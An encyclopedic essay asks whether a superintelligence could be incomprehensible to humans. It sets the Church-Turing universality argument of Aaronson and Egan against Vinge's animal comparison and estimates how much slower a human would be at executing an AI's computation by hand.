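# Could a superintelligence be incomprehensible to humans? The Church-Turing argument for a bounded gap

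## What it would mean for a superintelligence to be beyond human understanding

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether people could understand such a system. Some compare the gap to the one between humans and dogs, which can learn our routines but will never learn what a mortgage is. Others reject the comparison because a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can. They infer that a superintelligence would be faster and better informed than we are, but not beyond our understanding. The disagreement depends partly on what "understand" means, and partly on what mathematicians have proved about machines that run one another's programs.

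### Good, Vinge and the animal comparison

The idea of a machine that surpasses its makers goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this process the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he declined to say how the later machines would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is a fairly modest doubt, because people can learn principles they could not have guessed. Students now learn the principles of the microprocessor in a term, though an engineer in 1900 could not have guessed them.

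Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, quoted Good's definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point past which our existing models of the world stop working. He had first met this difficulty early in his writing career, when he proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence and the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces the reply from Vinge's memoir of the episode. By 1993, Vinge thought that other science-fiction writers had also run into "an opaque wall across the future".

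It is harder to tell how much Vinge was claiming about prediction, because his wording changed with the occasion. In a 1995 *Wired* interview (archived by Elon University), he said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". But when the economist Robin Hanson and others pressed him on a mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this left the shape of the later world entirely open and that he enjoyed speculating about it. Hanson replied, with some irritation, that the claim now amounted to little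 more than a forecast of big changes.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished a core claim from a strong one. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will create a future different in kind from anything in the past. The strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart, so the future after its arrival is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of this school. Vinge's interviews support the strong reading, but his considered statement of 1998 supports only the core claim. Even his 1993 essay describes what superhuman minds might be like, with parts that can merge, copy themselves and communicate at many speeds.

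Vinge also made an exception for people who change along with the technology. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec telling him that the transition would look smooth to anyone taking part in it: "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge accepted this, so his claim concerns people with the minds they have today.

Vinge gave two reasons for thinking the gap would be deep. In the interview *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), he imagined bringing Mark Twain to the present by time machine. Twain would be surprised, but someone could explain our world to him in a day or two, whereas nobody could explain it to a goldfish. The second reason, from the 1993 essay, relies on a distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. A strongly superhuman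 mind differs in more than speed, though Vinge admitted he could not say precisely how. He asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight.

### Five senses of comprehension

The Mark Twain example shows an ambiguity in the word "understand" that runs through the whole debate. Twain could not have predicted the 21st century, yet Vinge counts him as able to understand it. So someone can understand a thing they failed to predict, and people call other abilities understanding too. A single chess move is enough to distinguish five of them. Suppose a chess engine, a program that plays chess, gives up a rook for no visible return and delivers checkmate several moves later.

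| Sense | What a person can do with the engine's move |
|---|---|
| Predicting | Name the rook sacrifice before the engine plays it |
| Running | Carry out the engine's program by hand and arrive at the same move |
| Checking | Establish that the move wins, by whatever means |
| Following | Go through the winning analysis line by line and see that each step is correct |
| Grasping | Explain why the sacrifice works, use the idea in other games, and say what change in the position would ruin it |

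A clerk who has never seen a chessboard could run a chess program by hand from printed instructions and write down the rook move it produces, without knowing that the move belongs to a game. A player who asks another trusted engine whether the move wins has checked the move without following the reasoning behind it. People can also follow reasoning without grasping it. Many students work through a long proof and agree with every line, but still cannot say why the theorem is true.

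A person can also understand a chess engine's move without having predicted it or run any of the engine's search through the alternatives. A strong player who sees the finished game may need only a minute to work out that the rook lured away the piece guarding the king's back rank, and that the trick would have failed if the king had had an escape square.

Anyone who can run the whole program can also predict its next move, if they finish before the engine plays. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the former online encyclopedia of AI safety theory Arbital, allows for this. It says that a programmer who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". This is because if you could tell from your own knowledge of chess where the program would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it does.

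### Unpredictable moves with a predictable outcome

A weaker mind can still predict some things about a stronger one. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart. Asked to predict either player's next move, he would name the best move he could find. Still, he has a definite, testable belief that Kasparov will win. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. The passenger cannot predict the turn at any junction but is confident that they will reach the airport, because he knows that his friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the streets.

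Arbital makes the point more precise with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and that a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. You would give the same forecast for either player's next move, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move to which you gave a 1% chance, you should conclude that its search found something you missed and that you are in more trouble than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

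This seems paradoxical because the moves determine the result, but nobody has the computing power to trace their own move-by-move probabilities through to the end of the game. People instead base their belief about who will win on what they know about what the program searches for and how well it searches.

Forecasting is easier in chess because everyone knows the rules, which define winning. A forecaster who did not know a superintelligence's goals would have less information. Some inferences would still be possible, according to Arbital: a person who found an alien machine could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to move energy without knowing what the energy was for. The programmer Hal Finney made a similar but more modest point in the exchange with Vinge. He wrote that insects don't understand people in any ordinary sense, yet butterflies avoid us and cockroaches thrive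 in our kitchens, so even their crude models of the world are partly right about human behaviour. At the other extreme, in a very simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no machine can surprise them by improving on it.

So the strong claim that Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge's school goes too far. People cannot predict the particular choices of an intelligence superior to theirs, but they may still be able to make broad forecasts. This leaves open whether they could understand those choices afterwards if they were given the reasons.

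### Turing machines and universality

The case against the dog comparison rests on the idea of running a computation. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device modelled on a clerk doing sums on squared paper. This device, now called a Turing machine, has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite set of rules. At any moment the machine is in one of a fixed number of states. For a given state and symbol, a rule specifies what the head writes, which way it moves, and which state the machine enters next.

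Here is a complete machine with four rules. It starts in state A on the leftmost stroke in a row and leaves the row with an even number of strokes.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | stroke | right | B |
| B | stroke | stroke | right | A |
| A | blank | blank | stays | stop |
| B | blank | stroke | stays | stop |

Given three strokes, the machine passes through B, A and B, reaches the blank square in state B, adds a stroke and stops.

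A different machine can do the same job without having been built for it. Its tape holds a list of the four rules, the letter A to record the current state, and a copy of the three strokes with a mark under the first. Following its own rules, the second machine finds the line in the list that matches the recorded state and the marked symbol, makes the change that the line prescribes, moves the mark, updates the recorded state, and begins again. After four rounds, its copy shows four strokes. It takes many more steps than the original because its head has to travel back and forth between the list and the copy. None of its own rules are about odd and even numbers. If we replace the four lines with the much longer list that defines a chess engine, the same machine will produce the engine's moves.

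A machine of this sort is universal, or Turing complete: it can run any program that any Turing machine can run, given enough time and memory. Extra tapes or a larger alphabet may make it faster, but they do not let it solve more problems. An ordinary computer is universal except that its memory is finite. A person with a pencil is also universal, within the limits of their paper, patience and lifespan, because they can look up a line in a list and copy a symbol as well as any machine can.

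According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that can be computed by following a definite procedure. The logician Alonzo Church had proposed a quite different definition of computation, and Turing showed that the two definitions cover the same functions. Later definitions also cover the same functions, which is the main evidence for the thesis. Nobody can prove it outright, because "definite procedure" is an informal notion.

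The physical Church-Turing thesis makes a stronger claim, that no physical system can compute more than a Turing machine can. This is a claim about nature, so a discovery in physics could overturn it. For example, Turing proved that no Turing machine can tell in every case whether a given program will eventually stop, so a device that could do this would refute the physical thesis. Quantum computers do not refute it, because a Turing machine can simulate them, though very slowly. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) notes that better performance alone will never make an undecidable problem decidable.

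The physical Church-Turing thesis is hardly needed for an AI that runs on ordinary chips, because such an AI is already a program that a universal machine can run. The thesis matters for an AI on some unknown kind of hardware, and for the assumption that the human brain is no more than a computer.

### The bounded gap and its denial

Both sides can accept all the points above about Turing machines, and that a superintelligence would make choices nobody had predicted. They disagree about whether humans could understand a superintelligence.

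The bounded gap is the thesis that a superintelligence could exceed humans only in speed, memory and knowledge, not in the kind of thing it can understand. On this view, a human with enough time and paper and a good enough explanation could understand anything a superintelligence could. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the novelist Greg Egan have defended versions of this thesis. Aaronson does so in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) by appealing to universality.

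Denying that the gap is bounded means claiming that a superintelligence could understand some things that humans could not, however much time and help they had. This might be because the superintelligence thinks better rather than faster, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. It might also be because of cognitive closure, where a mind's own makeup prevents it from ever forming the concepts needed to understand some truth.

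## The argument from universal computation

### Aaronson's ceiling

Aaronson, a specialist in quantum computing, wrote *The Singularity Is Far* after reading the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which forecast that people would be able to upload their brains to computers by about 2045. Aaronson thought the forecast was compatible with known physics but much too early, and guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. The one idea he had "real trouble with" was that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs.

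His reply draws on the theory of abstract machines. One of the weakest kinds, the finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and nowhere to write. Suppose an automaton with ten states has to read a row of opening brackets, then a row of closing brackets, and report whether the rows are equally long. There are eleven counts from zero to ten but only ten states, so at least two counts, say four and seven, must leave the automaton in the same state. If four closing brackets follow, it will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

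A machine with a stack, a pile of counters that it can reach only from the top, does better. It can check that brackets match by adding a counter for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. But it can't check whether three rows of different symbols are equally long, because matching the second row uses up the pile. A Turing machine, which has a tape that it can go back over, can do both.

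Aaronson points out that past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, so no further kind of machine is as far above the Turing machine as the Turing machine is above the finite automaton. If minds are like machines in this respect, and humans are already past the threshold, then an AI has no higher one to cross. It could still be much faster. Aaronson imagines a human who thinks at ten thousand times our rate, and concludes that we could understand the history made by such beings only "by playing it in extreme slow motion". An ordinary person would need more than a year to think through an hour of the fast thinker's thoughts.

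Aaronson did not claim that the theory of computation proves this about minds. A reader, Anna Salamon, asked him how strong he thought the analogy was between levels of intelligence and classes of computation. He answered, "Not all that strong, but maybe stronger than your comment would suggest." He could believe that humans are universal in a sense that rats and mice are not, because people seem able to "feed in an arbitrary program". Salamon suspected that a trained mouse could do the same.

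He used the same idea when discussing the Doomsday Argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the observers who will ever live. If 100 billion people have lived so far and 100 trillion eventually will, only one person in a thousand is born as early as we were, so our early position is evidence against such a large future. Another reader, Michael Vassar, suggested that technology might change people so much that they would no longer belong in the same group for the draw. Aaronson replied that these future people might well run a million times faster than he did, but because of the Church-Turing thesis he had trouble putting them in a different group, so he still had to ask why he was not one of them. Vassar objected that a group defined by universality would exclude many humans but include brains the size of Jupiter.

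### Egan's notebook

Egan expressed a similar view in a 2008 interview with the philosopher Russell Blackford for the magazine *Aurealis*. Blackford posted an extract online as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). The two were discussing how science has undercut human self-importance since Copernicus. Egan thought this process had a limit, because humans have crossed a threshold that puts us on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

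He illustrated this with two of his computers. He could program his 1988 Amiga 500 to do anything his 2008 iMac did, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so he would need about 2,400 of them to match the two gigabytes of memory that many iMacs had in 2008.

Egan was more tentative when he moved from computers to minds: "I suspect that something broadly similar applies". Other beings might think faster or have access to more facts, but he expected them to use the same general-purpose mental tools as we do. He believed that, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook", we could understand whatever aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation told us.

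The person in Egan's example listens to an explanation from someone who already understands the subject, and uses the notebook to keep track of it. Aaronson imagines people going slowly over a history that has already happened. The theorems about universal machines guarantee only that a person could work through an alien's or an AI's program by hand, one instruction at a time, which neither example describes.

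A reader of the interview who signed as "D" raised a related difficulty. The chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka ran on the same hardware, but Rybka played about 400 rating points better, enough that it should win about ten of every eleven points. The computer is universal in the sense that someone can load either program into it, but this does not make Chessmaster as good as Rybka. Egan could reply that people also acquire better programs, as they do when they learn algebra, and that this is what general-purpose tools are for. But the theorems do not establish whether humans can learn every useful method of thinking, which is a question about human learning.

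### Aaronson's later statements

Aaronson has since changed his mind about Kurzweil. In 2022 he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. That November, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he recalled dismissing Kurzweil's idea that enough computing power would produce intelligence, and admitted that Kurzweil had been "way more right than most of us expected".

He also changed his description of superintelligence, which in 2008 had been only a faster human. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he described a mind as far beyond John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the 20th century, as von Neumann was beyond an average person "in understanding and insight", rather than in "mere memory or calculation speed". He saw no reason why such a mind should be physically impossible, since the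 birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply had all restricted the size of the human brain. This idea is close to Bostrom's quality superintelligence, but it is still compatible with a bounded gap, because other people could learn von Neumann's results from him, however slowly.

Since then, his remarks about animals have mostly concerned power. In the November lecture, he granted for the sake of argument that we might be about as powerless to stop a superintelligent AI as chimpanzees are to stop us. He told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023) that the arrival of much more intelligent entities would be an enormous deal, as the arrival of humans was for other animals. But he complained that if you assume an AI is as far beyond us as we are beyond orangutans, and just as hard for us to control, you have assumed from the start that trying to control it is futile. In *Why am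 I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he attributed to Yudkowsky, without endorsing it, the view that nothing in the history of civilisation has prepared us for such a large difference in quality.

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from early 2024, he described a possible future in which AI surpasses von Neumann and becomes "to us as we are to chimpanzees". His main concern there was how the AI would treat us. Chimpanzees can neither control nor understand humans, so the comparison does not show which inability he had in mind. He does not take back the claim about a computational ceiling in any of these remarks, but he no longer describes superintelligence as a matter of clock speed alone.

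### The argument in four premises

Neither Aaronson nor Egan set out a formal argument. To get from universality to the bounded gap, a defender needs something like the following:

1. Whatever a physically realisable AI does is computable.
2. A human with instructions, paper and time can execute any program.
3. Executing it by hand slows it down only by a bounded factor.
4. Whoever can execute a mind's computation can understand that mind.

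Therefore, the gap between humans and a superintelligence is bounded.

The first two premises imply that a person with a pencil could reproduce the AI's behaviour. The third limits how long this would take, and according to the fourth, carrying out the computation amounts to understanding it. Computability theory and physics bear directly on the first two premises.

### Whether everything an AI does is computable

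Doubts about computability arise only for an AI that runs on something other than ordinary chips. One doubt is about machines that do many things at once, whereas Turing analysed a person working alone, one step at a time. Harald Striepe, a reader commenting on the Egan interview, objected that the brain is highly parallel, which he considered different from "executing a single stream of tasks".

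In *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980), Turing's former student Robin Gandy considered machines, including parallel ones, that change in discrete steps according to fixed rules. He assumed that their parts have a minimum size and that influences between them have a maximum speed, so each part responds only to its near surroundings in a single step. He proved that such a machine can compute only what a Turing machine can, however many of its parts work at once.

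For example, suppose a million lamps all switch on or off at each tick of a clock, depending on which of their neighbours are lit. A clerk can copy the current pattern onto paper, work out each lamp's next state in turn, and write the results on a second sheet. This takes a million small calculations per tick but produces the same pattern.

Gandy left out analogue machines, which use continuously varying quantities such as voltages. A Turing machine cannot write down an arbitrary voltage exactly, because this might take infinitely many digits. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a neural network could compute functions that no Turing machine can if its connection strengths were real numbers of unlimited precision. The extra power comes from information stored in the infinitely many digits. In a real component, however, random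 noise from heat swamps all but the first several digits. A digital simulation that keeps a few more digits than that, and adds random noise of the same size, should behave like another copy of the device. The device's own runs differ because of the noise, so the simulation doesn't have to reproduce any particular one.

The physicist David Deutsch restated the Church-Turing thesis as an explicit principle about nature in *Quantum Theory, the Church-Turing Principle and the Universal Quantum Computer* (1985). According to this principle, a universal machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch argued that classical physics violates the principle because classical quantities vary continuously, but that quantum physics is compatible with it if the universal machine is a quantum computer.

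A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, so the only difficulty is the time and memory required. The most direct way to simulate one with 300 quantum bits is to keep a list of 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A clerk could save paper by adding up the contributions of the machine's possible histories one at a time and reusing the same sheets, but the number of histories generally grows exponentially too. A quantum AI would therefore cast doubt on the premise that the slowdown is bounded, not the premise that the AI is computable.

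A machine that makes random choices can produce a truly random sequence, which a Turing machine cannot. However, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956) that adding a fair coin to a computer does not let it compute any function it could not compute before. A person running a program by hand could toss a coin whenever the program called for one, or read the tosses from a record to repeat a particular run.

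Current language models also suggest that little depends on true randomness. They choose each word or part of a word by sampling from a list of probabilities. In his 2024 talk, Aaronson described a watermarking method he had devised that steers these choices with a pseudorandom function, a fixed procedure whose results look random to anyone without the key. An ordinary user would not notice any difference in the text.

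A more basic challenge is hypercomputation, which is any process that computes something no Turing machine can. In his doctoral work of 1939, Turing described an imaginary machine with an "oracle" that determines in one step whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. Even this machine cannot determine in every case whether machines with the same oracle will stop. A machine with a stronger oracle could, and there is an endless series of ever stronger oracles. So mathematicians can define machines above Aaronson's ceiling, which applies only to physically possible machines.

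One imaginary machine of this kind takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the one after that, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds, so it could run any program and report whether the program ever stopped. But the steps would soon have to be shorter than any known physical process. Some solutions to the equations of general relativity contain regions where an observer could receive, in a finite time, the result of a computation that runs forever elsewhere. Nobody has shown that our universe contains such a region or that a computer could survive there. Even if someone built a hypercomputer, a finite number of correct answers would not prove that it could handle every case.

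The physicist Roger Penrose thinks human thought is non-computable. If he is right, a computable AI would lack an ability that we have, which is the reverse of the dog comparison. As an example, he says people can see that the axioms of set theory are consistent. Aaronson replied that he did not know how to measure anyone's performance on that task, since an AI can always say it sees this too.

Hypercomputation is logically possible, but there is no evidence for it. The AI systems that people build do not use it, so the premise seems to hold for them.

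Egan's exception for real-time events is a different kind of limit. Suppose a program drives a car, and someone executes the program with pencil and paper. Given a recording from the car's cameras, they will eventually work out the correct instruction to brake, but long after the collision. They need the recording because what the cameras capture next depends on what the car has just done. Similarly, a person can reproduce an AI's side of a conversation from a transcript of what the other party said, but cannot take the AI's place during the conversation. So even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that people could understand what a superintelligence has already done, not that they could keep up with one or intervene in time.

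### Whether a person can execute any program

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), which introduced the Turing machine, Turing argued that a human clerk can use only a limited number of symbols, because if there were too many, some would be similar enough to confuse. The clerk can also take in only a few squares at once. Turing's example was that we cannot tell at a glance whether two long rows of nines have the same number of digits. For similar reasons, he assumed that the clerk has a limited number of states of mind. He concluded that a clerk who follows fixed rules can do no more than a Turing machine.

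The argument for a bounded gap needs the converse, that the clerk can do everything the machine can. A literate adult can carry out each step, which only requires looking up a line and copying a symbol.

A clerk would die before finishing a long enough program. Turing's paper contains a partial answer to this problem, although he was making a different point. He observed that a clerk can stop work at any moment and forget all about it, if he leaves a note explaining how to go on. Somebody else can continue from the note, so a succession of clerks could finish a program that takes thousands of years. But no single person would have executed it, which weakens any claim that a single person could understand the program by executing it.

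People also make mistakes. A clerk who gets one step in a thousand wrong will make about a thousand errors in a million steps, and a single error can ruin everything that follows. Suppose the clerk does every step five times and accepts the result that comes up at least three times. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of three or more in five attempts is about one in 100 million, so the chance of any uncorrected error in the million steps is about one in a hundred. Longer programs need more repetitions per step, but that number grows slowly compared with the length of the program.

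In principle, the clerk can also carry out a program that learns or rewrites itself, by keeping the program in the notebook and changing the relevant lines whenever its instructions require it. The clerk needs the complete program at the start and a record of everything the AI later received from outside.

The premise is false without the notebook, because the universal machine is the person and the notebook together. A brain can be in only a limited number of distinguishable states, so a person working entirely in their head is a finite automaton, though a very large one, and will fail the bracket test if the rows are long enough. Paper removes this limit, just as floppy disks make up for the Amiga's small memory.

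This division of labour explains why another of Striepe's objections to Egan does not refute the premise. Striepe argued that understanding a complicated set of relationships requires holding enough of them in mind at once. That may be true of understanding, but the clerk only needs to look at one symbol and one line of the rules at a time and can leave everything else on paper.

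## How large the slowdown would be

The argument's third premise is that executing an AI's program by hand slows it down only by a bounded factor. People who discuss this premise often confuse two slowdowns that can differ enormously in size.

### Two kinds of slowdown

The clock-speed slowdown is how many times slower one mind is than another that takes the same kind of mental steps. Aaronson imagines a human who thinks at ten thousand times our rate. Every step in that person's thinking would be a guess, a doubt or an inference of a kind people ordinarily make.

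The emulation slowdown is how many times slower a mind's program runs when a human executes each of its elementary operations by hand. These operations act on numbers or symbols, and one thought may take billions of them.

If two equally clever people think at about the same speed, the clock-speed slowdown between them is about one. If one of them tried to emulate the other's brain on paper, the slowdown would be far larger. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson uses a round figure of 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if the emulation needed only one calculation per synapse to advance by one second, and each calculation took ten seconds, emulating that second would take about 32 million years.

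Universality doesn't guarantee that an AI's thinking divides into steps that a person could carry out as thoughts. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson moves within a few lines from machines that simulate one another to a fast human, and so from the slowdown of simulating a machine to the slowdown of thinking the same thoughts at ordinary human speed. His example fits an uploaded human brain running on fast hardware. For an AI built another way, a defender of the bounded gap would need a further argument that it thinks in steps like ours.

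### The cost of simulating one machine on another

Computer scientists have worked out how much longer a simulation takes in the simplest cases. If a Turing machine with several tapes finishes a job in T steps, a machine with one tape can do the same job in about T² steps. *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, by Hartmanis and Stearns, established this "square law."

The one-tape machine stores the contents of all the original machine's tapes on its single tape, with marks to show where each head would be. To imitate one step of the original, it has to sweep along the tape and find all the marks. In T steps the original can visit at most about T squares on each tape, so a sweep takes up to about T moves, and T sweeps take up to about T². A run of a million steps could therefore become a run of a trillion. For some jobs, such as checking whether a long word reads the same backwards,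 no one-tape machine can avoid this squaring, so the slowdown factor grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of staying constant.

A second tape greatly reduces the slowdown. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns proved in 1966 that if a machine with any fixed number of tapes takes T steps, a two-tape machine can do the same work in about T log T steps, where log T is roughly the number of times you must double 1 to reach T. *Programming Turing Machines Is Hard* (2010) presents the theorem and its history.

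Their method keeps the simulated heads in one place and slides the contents of the tapes past them. The symbols near a head sit in small zones with some spare room, and those further away sit in zones that double in size. Most steps change only the smallest zones. A zone of a thousand squares needs repacking about once in a thousand steps, so on average it adds no more work per step than a zone of two squares. A run of T steps needs only about log T zones. The second tape serves as scratch space, so that a block can be moved in one pass.

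For a run of a million steps, log T is about 20, and for a run a trillion times longer, it is about 60. The slowdown also includes a fixed multiplier that depends on details of the program, such as the length of its list of rules. So the slowdown is nearly constant, but it rises slowly as the run gets longer.

A clerk with numbered sheets in filing cabinets can go straight to the sheet he needs, which a machine with a tape cannot do. He still has to walk farther in a bigger archive, but a real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so the archive has a fixed size and the length of his walks is limited. The slowdown is therefore limited for any particular AI on ordinary chips, and the premise is true in that case.

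The upper limit on the slowdown depends on the AI, however. If engineers give an AI a thousand times as many chips, all working at once, a lone clerk still has to do the operations one by one, so his slowdown becomes a thousand times greater. No single figure covers every AI that people might build, apart from any limit that physics sets on computers.

### Why a quantum AI would be different

The slowdown could be much larger if the clerk were simulating a quantum computer. The number of steps needed to solve a problem can grow polynomially with the problem's size, n, like n² or n³, or exponentially, like 2ⁿ. When n rises from 50 to 100, n² becomes four times as large, while 2ⁿ becomes about 10¹⁵ times as large.

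In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor a number into primes in polynomial time. As Aaronson notes, the fastest known method for an ordinary computer takes far longer on large numbers, and much internet encryption relies on this difficulty. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer, or a person with a pencil, to simulate quantum computers in general.

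Someone may still discover an efficient way to simulate a quantum computer on an ordinary one. Aaronson calls the superiority of quantum computers a plausible conjecture rather than a theorem. Even proving that ordinary computers have no fast method for factoring would first require a proof that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve, which is the P versus NP problem. Aaronson also notes that the choice between quantum and ordinary machines changes the running time by an exponential factor at most. So the clerk would still finish any given job, but his slowdown would, as far as anyone knows, grow without limit as the jobs got bigger.

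### A language model worked by hand

For an AI on ordinary chips, we can estimate the emulation slowdown with simple arithmetic. The following figures are illustrative.

Suppose a language model has 5 × 10¹¹ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, or about 10¹² per token. Suppose also that a computer produces 100 tokens a second and a clerk needs ten seconds for each operation.

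| Who does the arithmetic | One token | A million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | 0.01 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| One clerk | 317,000 years | 317 billion years |
| Eight billion people in perfect parallel | 21 minutes | 40 years |

The clerk's slowdown is a factor of 10¹⁵, a hundred billion times the factor of ten thousand in Aaronson's example. He would need about 23 times the age of the universe to write out a million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels.

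At 100 numbers to a sheet, the parameters alone would fill five billion sheets of Egan's "very large notebook", a stack about 500 kilometres high. Copying them out at ten seconds a number would take the clerk about 158,000 years, and he would have to do this before starting on the first token.

Sharing the work among everyone in the world would cut the time to 21 minutes per token, if nobody ever had to wait for anyone else. Each person would look after about 62 parameters, less than a full sheet, and do 125 operations per token. But a model calculates in layers, and each layer uses the results of the one before, so people would spend much of their time passing slips of paper around the world. They could not work on many tokens at once either, because each new token depends on the ones already written.

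The estimate is crude in other ways. Ten seconds is quick for multiplying two several-digit numbers, and it leaves no time for fetching sheets, sleeping or repeating steps to catch mistakes. But many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If ours used a tenth of them, the clerk would need about 32,000 years per token. Corrections like these might change the total by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction, which makes little difference to a slowdown of 10¹⁵.

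Reading the model's text would be much faster than reproducing it. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, about 18 times as long as the computer took to write them. If the text set out the model's reasoning in full, in steps a reader could follow, the relevant slowdown would be closer to 18 than to 10¹⁵. But if much of the reasoning took place in the arithmetic and did not appear in the text, the reader would need another way to recover it, and emulation is the only one that universality guarantees.

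### Whether "in principle" is enough

A defender of the bounded gap can accept all these figures and reply that 10¹⁵ is still finite. Critics think this makes the thesis empty. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, people who argue from Turing completeness forget that humans lack the unlimited time and space of an ideal Turing machine. An ant with billions of years and "galaxies of notebooks" could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant has existed or ever will. It is also unclear who would have set the ant up to use its notebooks well.

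The essay mainly argues against a different claim, that AIs will never greatly outperform people because the hardest problems are too hard for everyone. The reply to that claim also applies here. Even if each increase in problem size multiplies the work by the same amount for two agents, one that is thousands or millions of times faster can still solve much larger problems before the work becomes too much for it. Knowing only that two minds belong to the same class of machine therefore tells us little about what each will manage to do.

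The defender's best answer is that the thesis concerns what kind of thing people can understand, rather than what they will have time to understand. The other side idealises in the same way. Vinge supposes that a sped-up dog has a thousand years, and argues that the time would not help it. A defender can likewise suppose that a human has extra time, and argue that the human would benefit.

Aaronson himself accepts that limits on computing resources are sometimes irrelevant. If a program stops only after 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, its output is as definite a mathematical fact as if it had stopped after ten. He thinks complexity theory is of little help when we want to know only whether one fact determines another, however long the chain of inference between them. The bounded-gap thesis holds if it claims only that an AI's output follows from its program and inputs by steps a person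 could take, but that is a claim about the AI's output, and the thesis was supposed to be about human understanding.

Most of his essay, written three years after *The Singularity Is Far*, argues that philosophers should care about feasibility. He thinks some quantitative gaps are so vast that we have to treat them as qualitative, such as the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. He complains that computability theory rests on the distinction between finite and infinite, which is "serenely insensitive to distinctions that we actually care about".

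One of those distinctions is between knowing something and having a procedure that would eventually produce it. When Aaronson was writing, the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has about 13 million digits. A short program would be certain to find the next prime after it, and mathematicians can say in advance how many steps would be enough. Yet nobody would say that we know this second prime. Aaronson's explanation is that we have an efficient way to write out the digits of the first number but no method proven to find the second efficiently. A person with a superintelligence's program and a pencil likewise has a procedure that is certain to produce its conclusions, but does not yet know what they are.

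Aaronson's discussion of the Turing test poses a more direct problem for his earlier argument. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. Aaronson supposes that no judge would need more than 10²⁰ bits of conversation. Someone could then in theory make a table of every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable reply beside each one. The table would be too big for the observable universe, but it would be finite, and a program that looked up its replies there would pass the test. He concludes that anyone who thinks machines cannot pass has to argue about the resources they would need, because computability is no obstacle.

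He adds in passing that even a finite automaton could do the job. If size doesn't matter, a finite automaton can do any task of limited length that a Turing machine can. An automaton with three billion states would pass the bracket test on any row that a person could write in a lifetime at one bracket a second. So a defender who ignores resources can no longer appeal to the hierarchy of machines on which the argument for a ceiling was based.

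One reply is that the automaton needs more states, and so a new design, each time the task gets longer, whereas the clerk can follow the same rules and ask for more paper. This difference is real, but it concerns how much of the machine has to grow, which is itself a question about resources.

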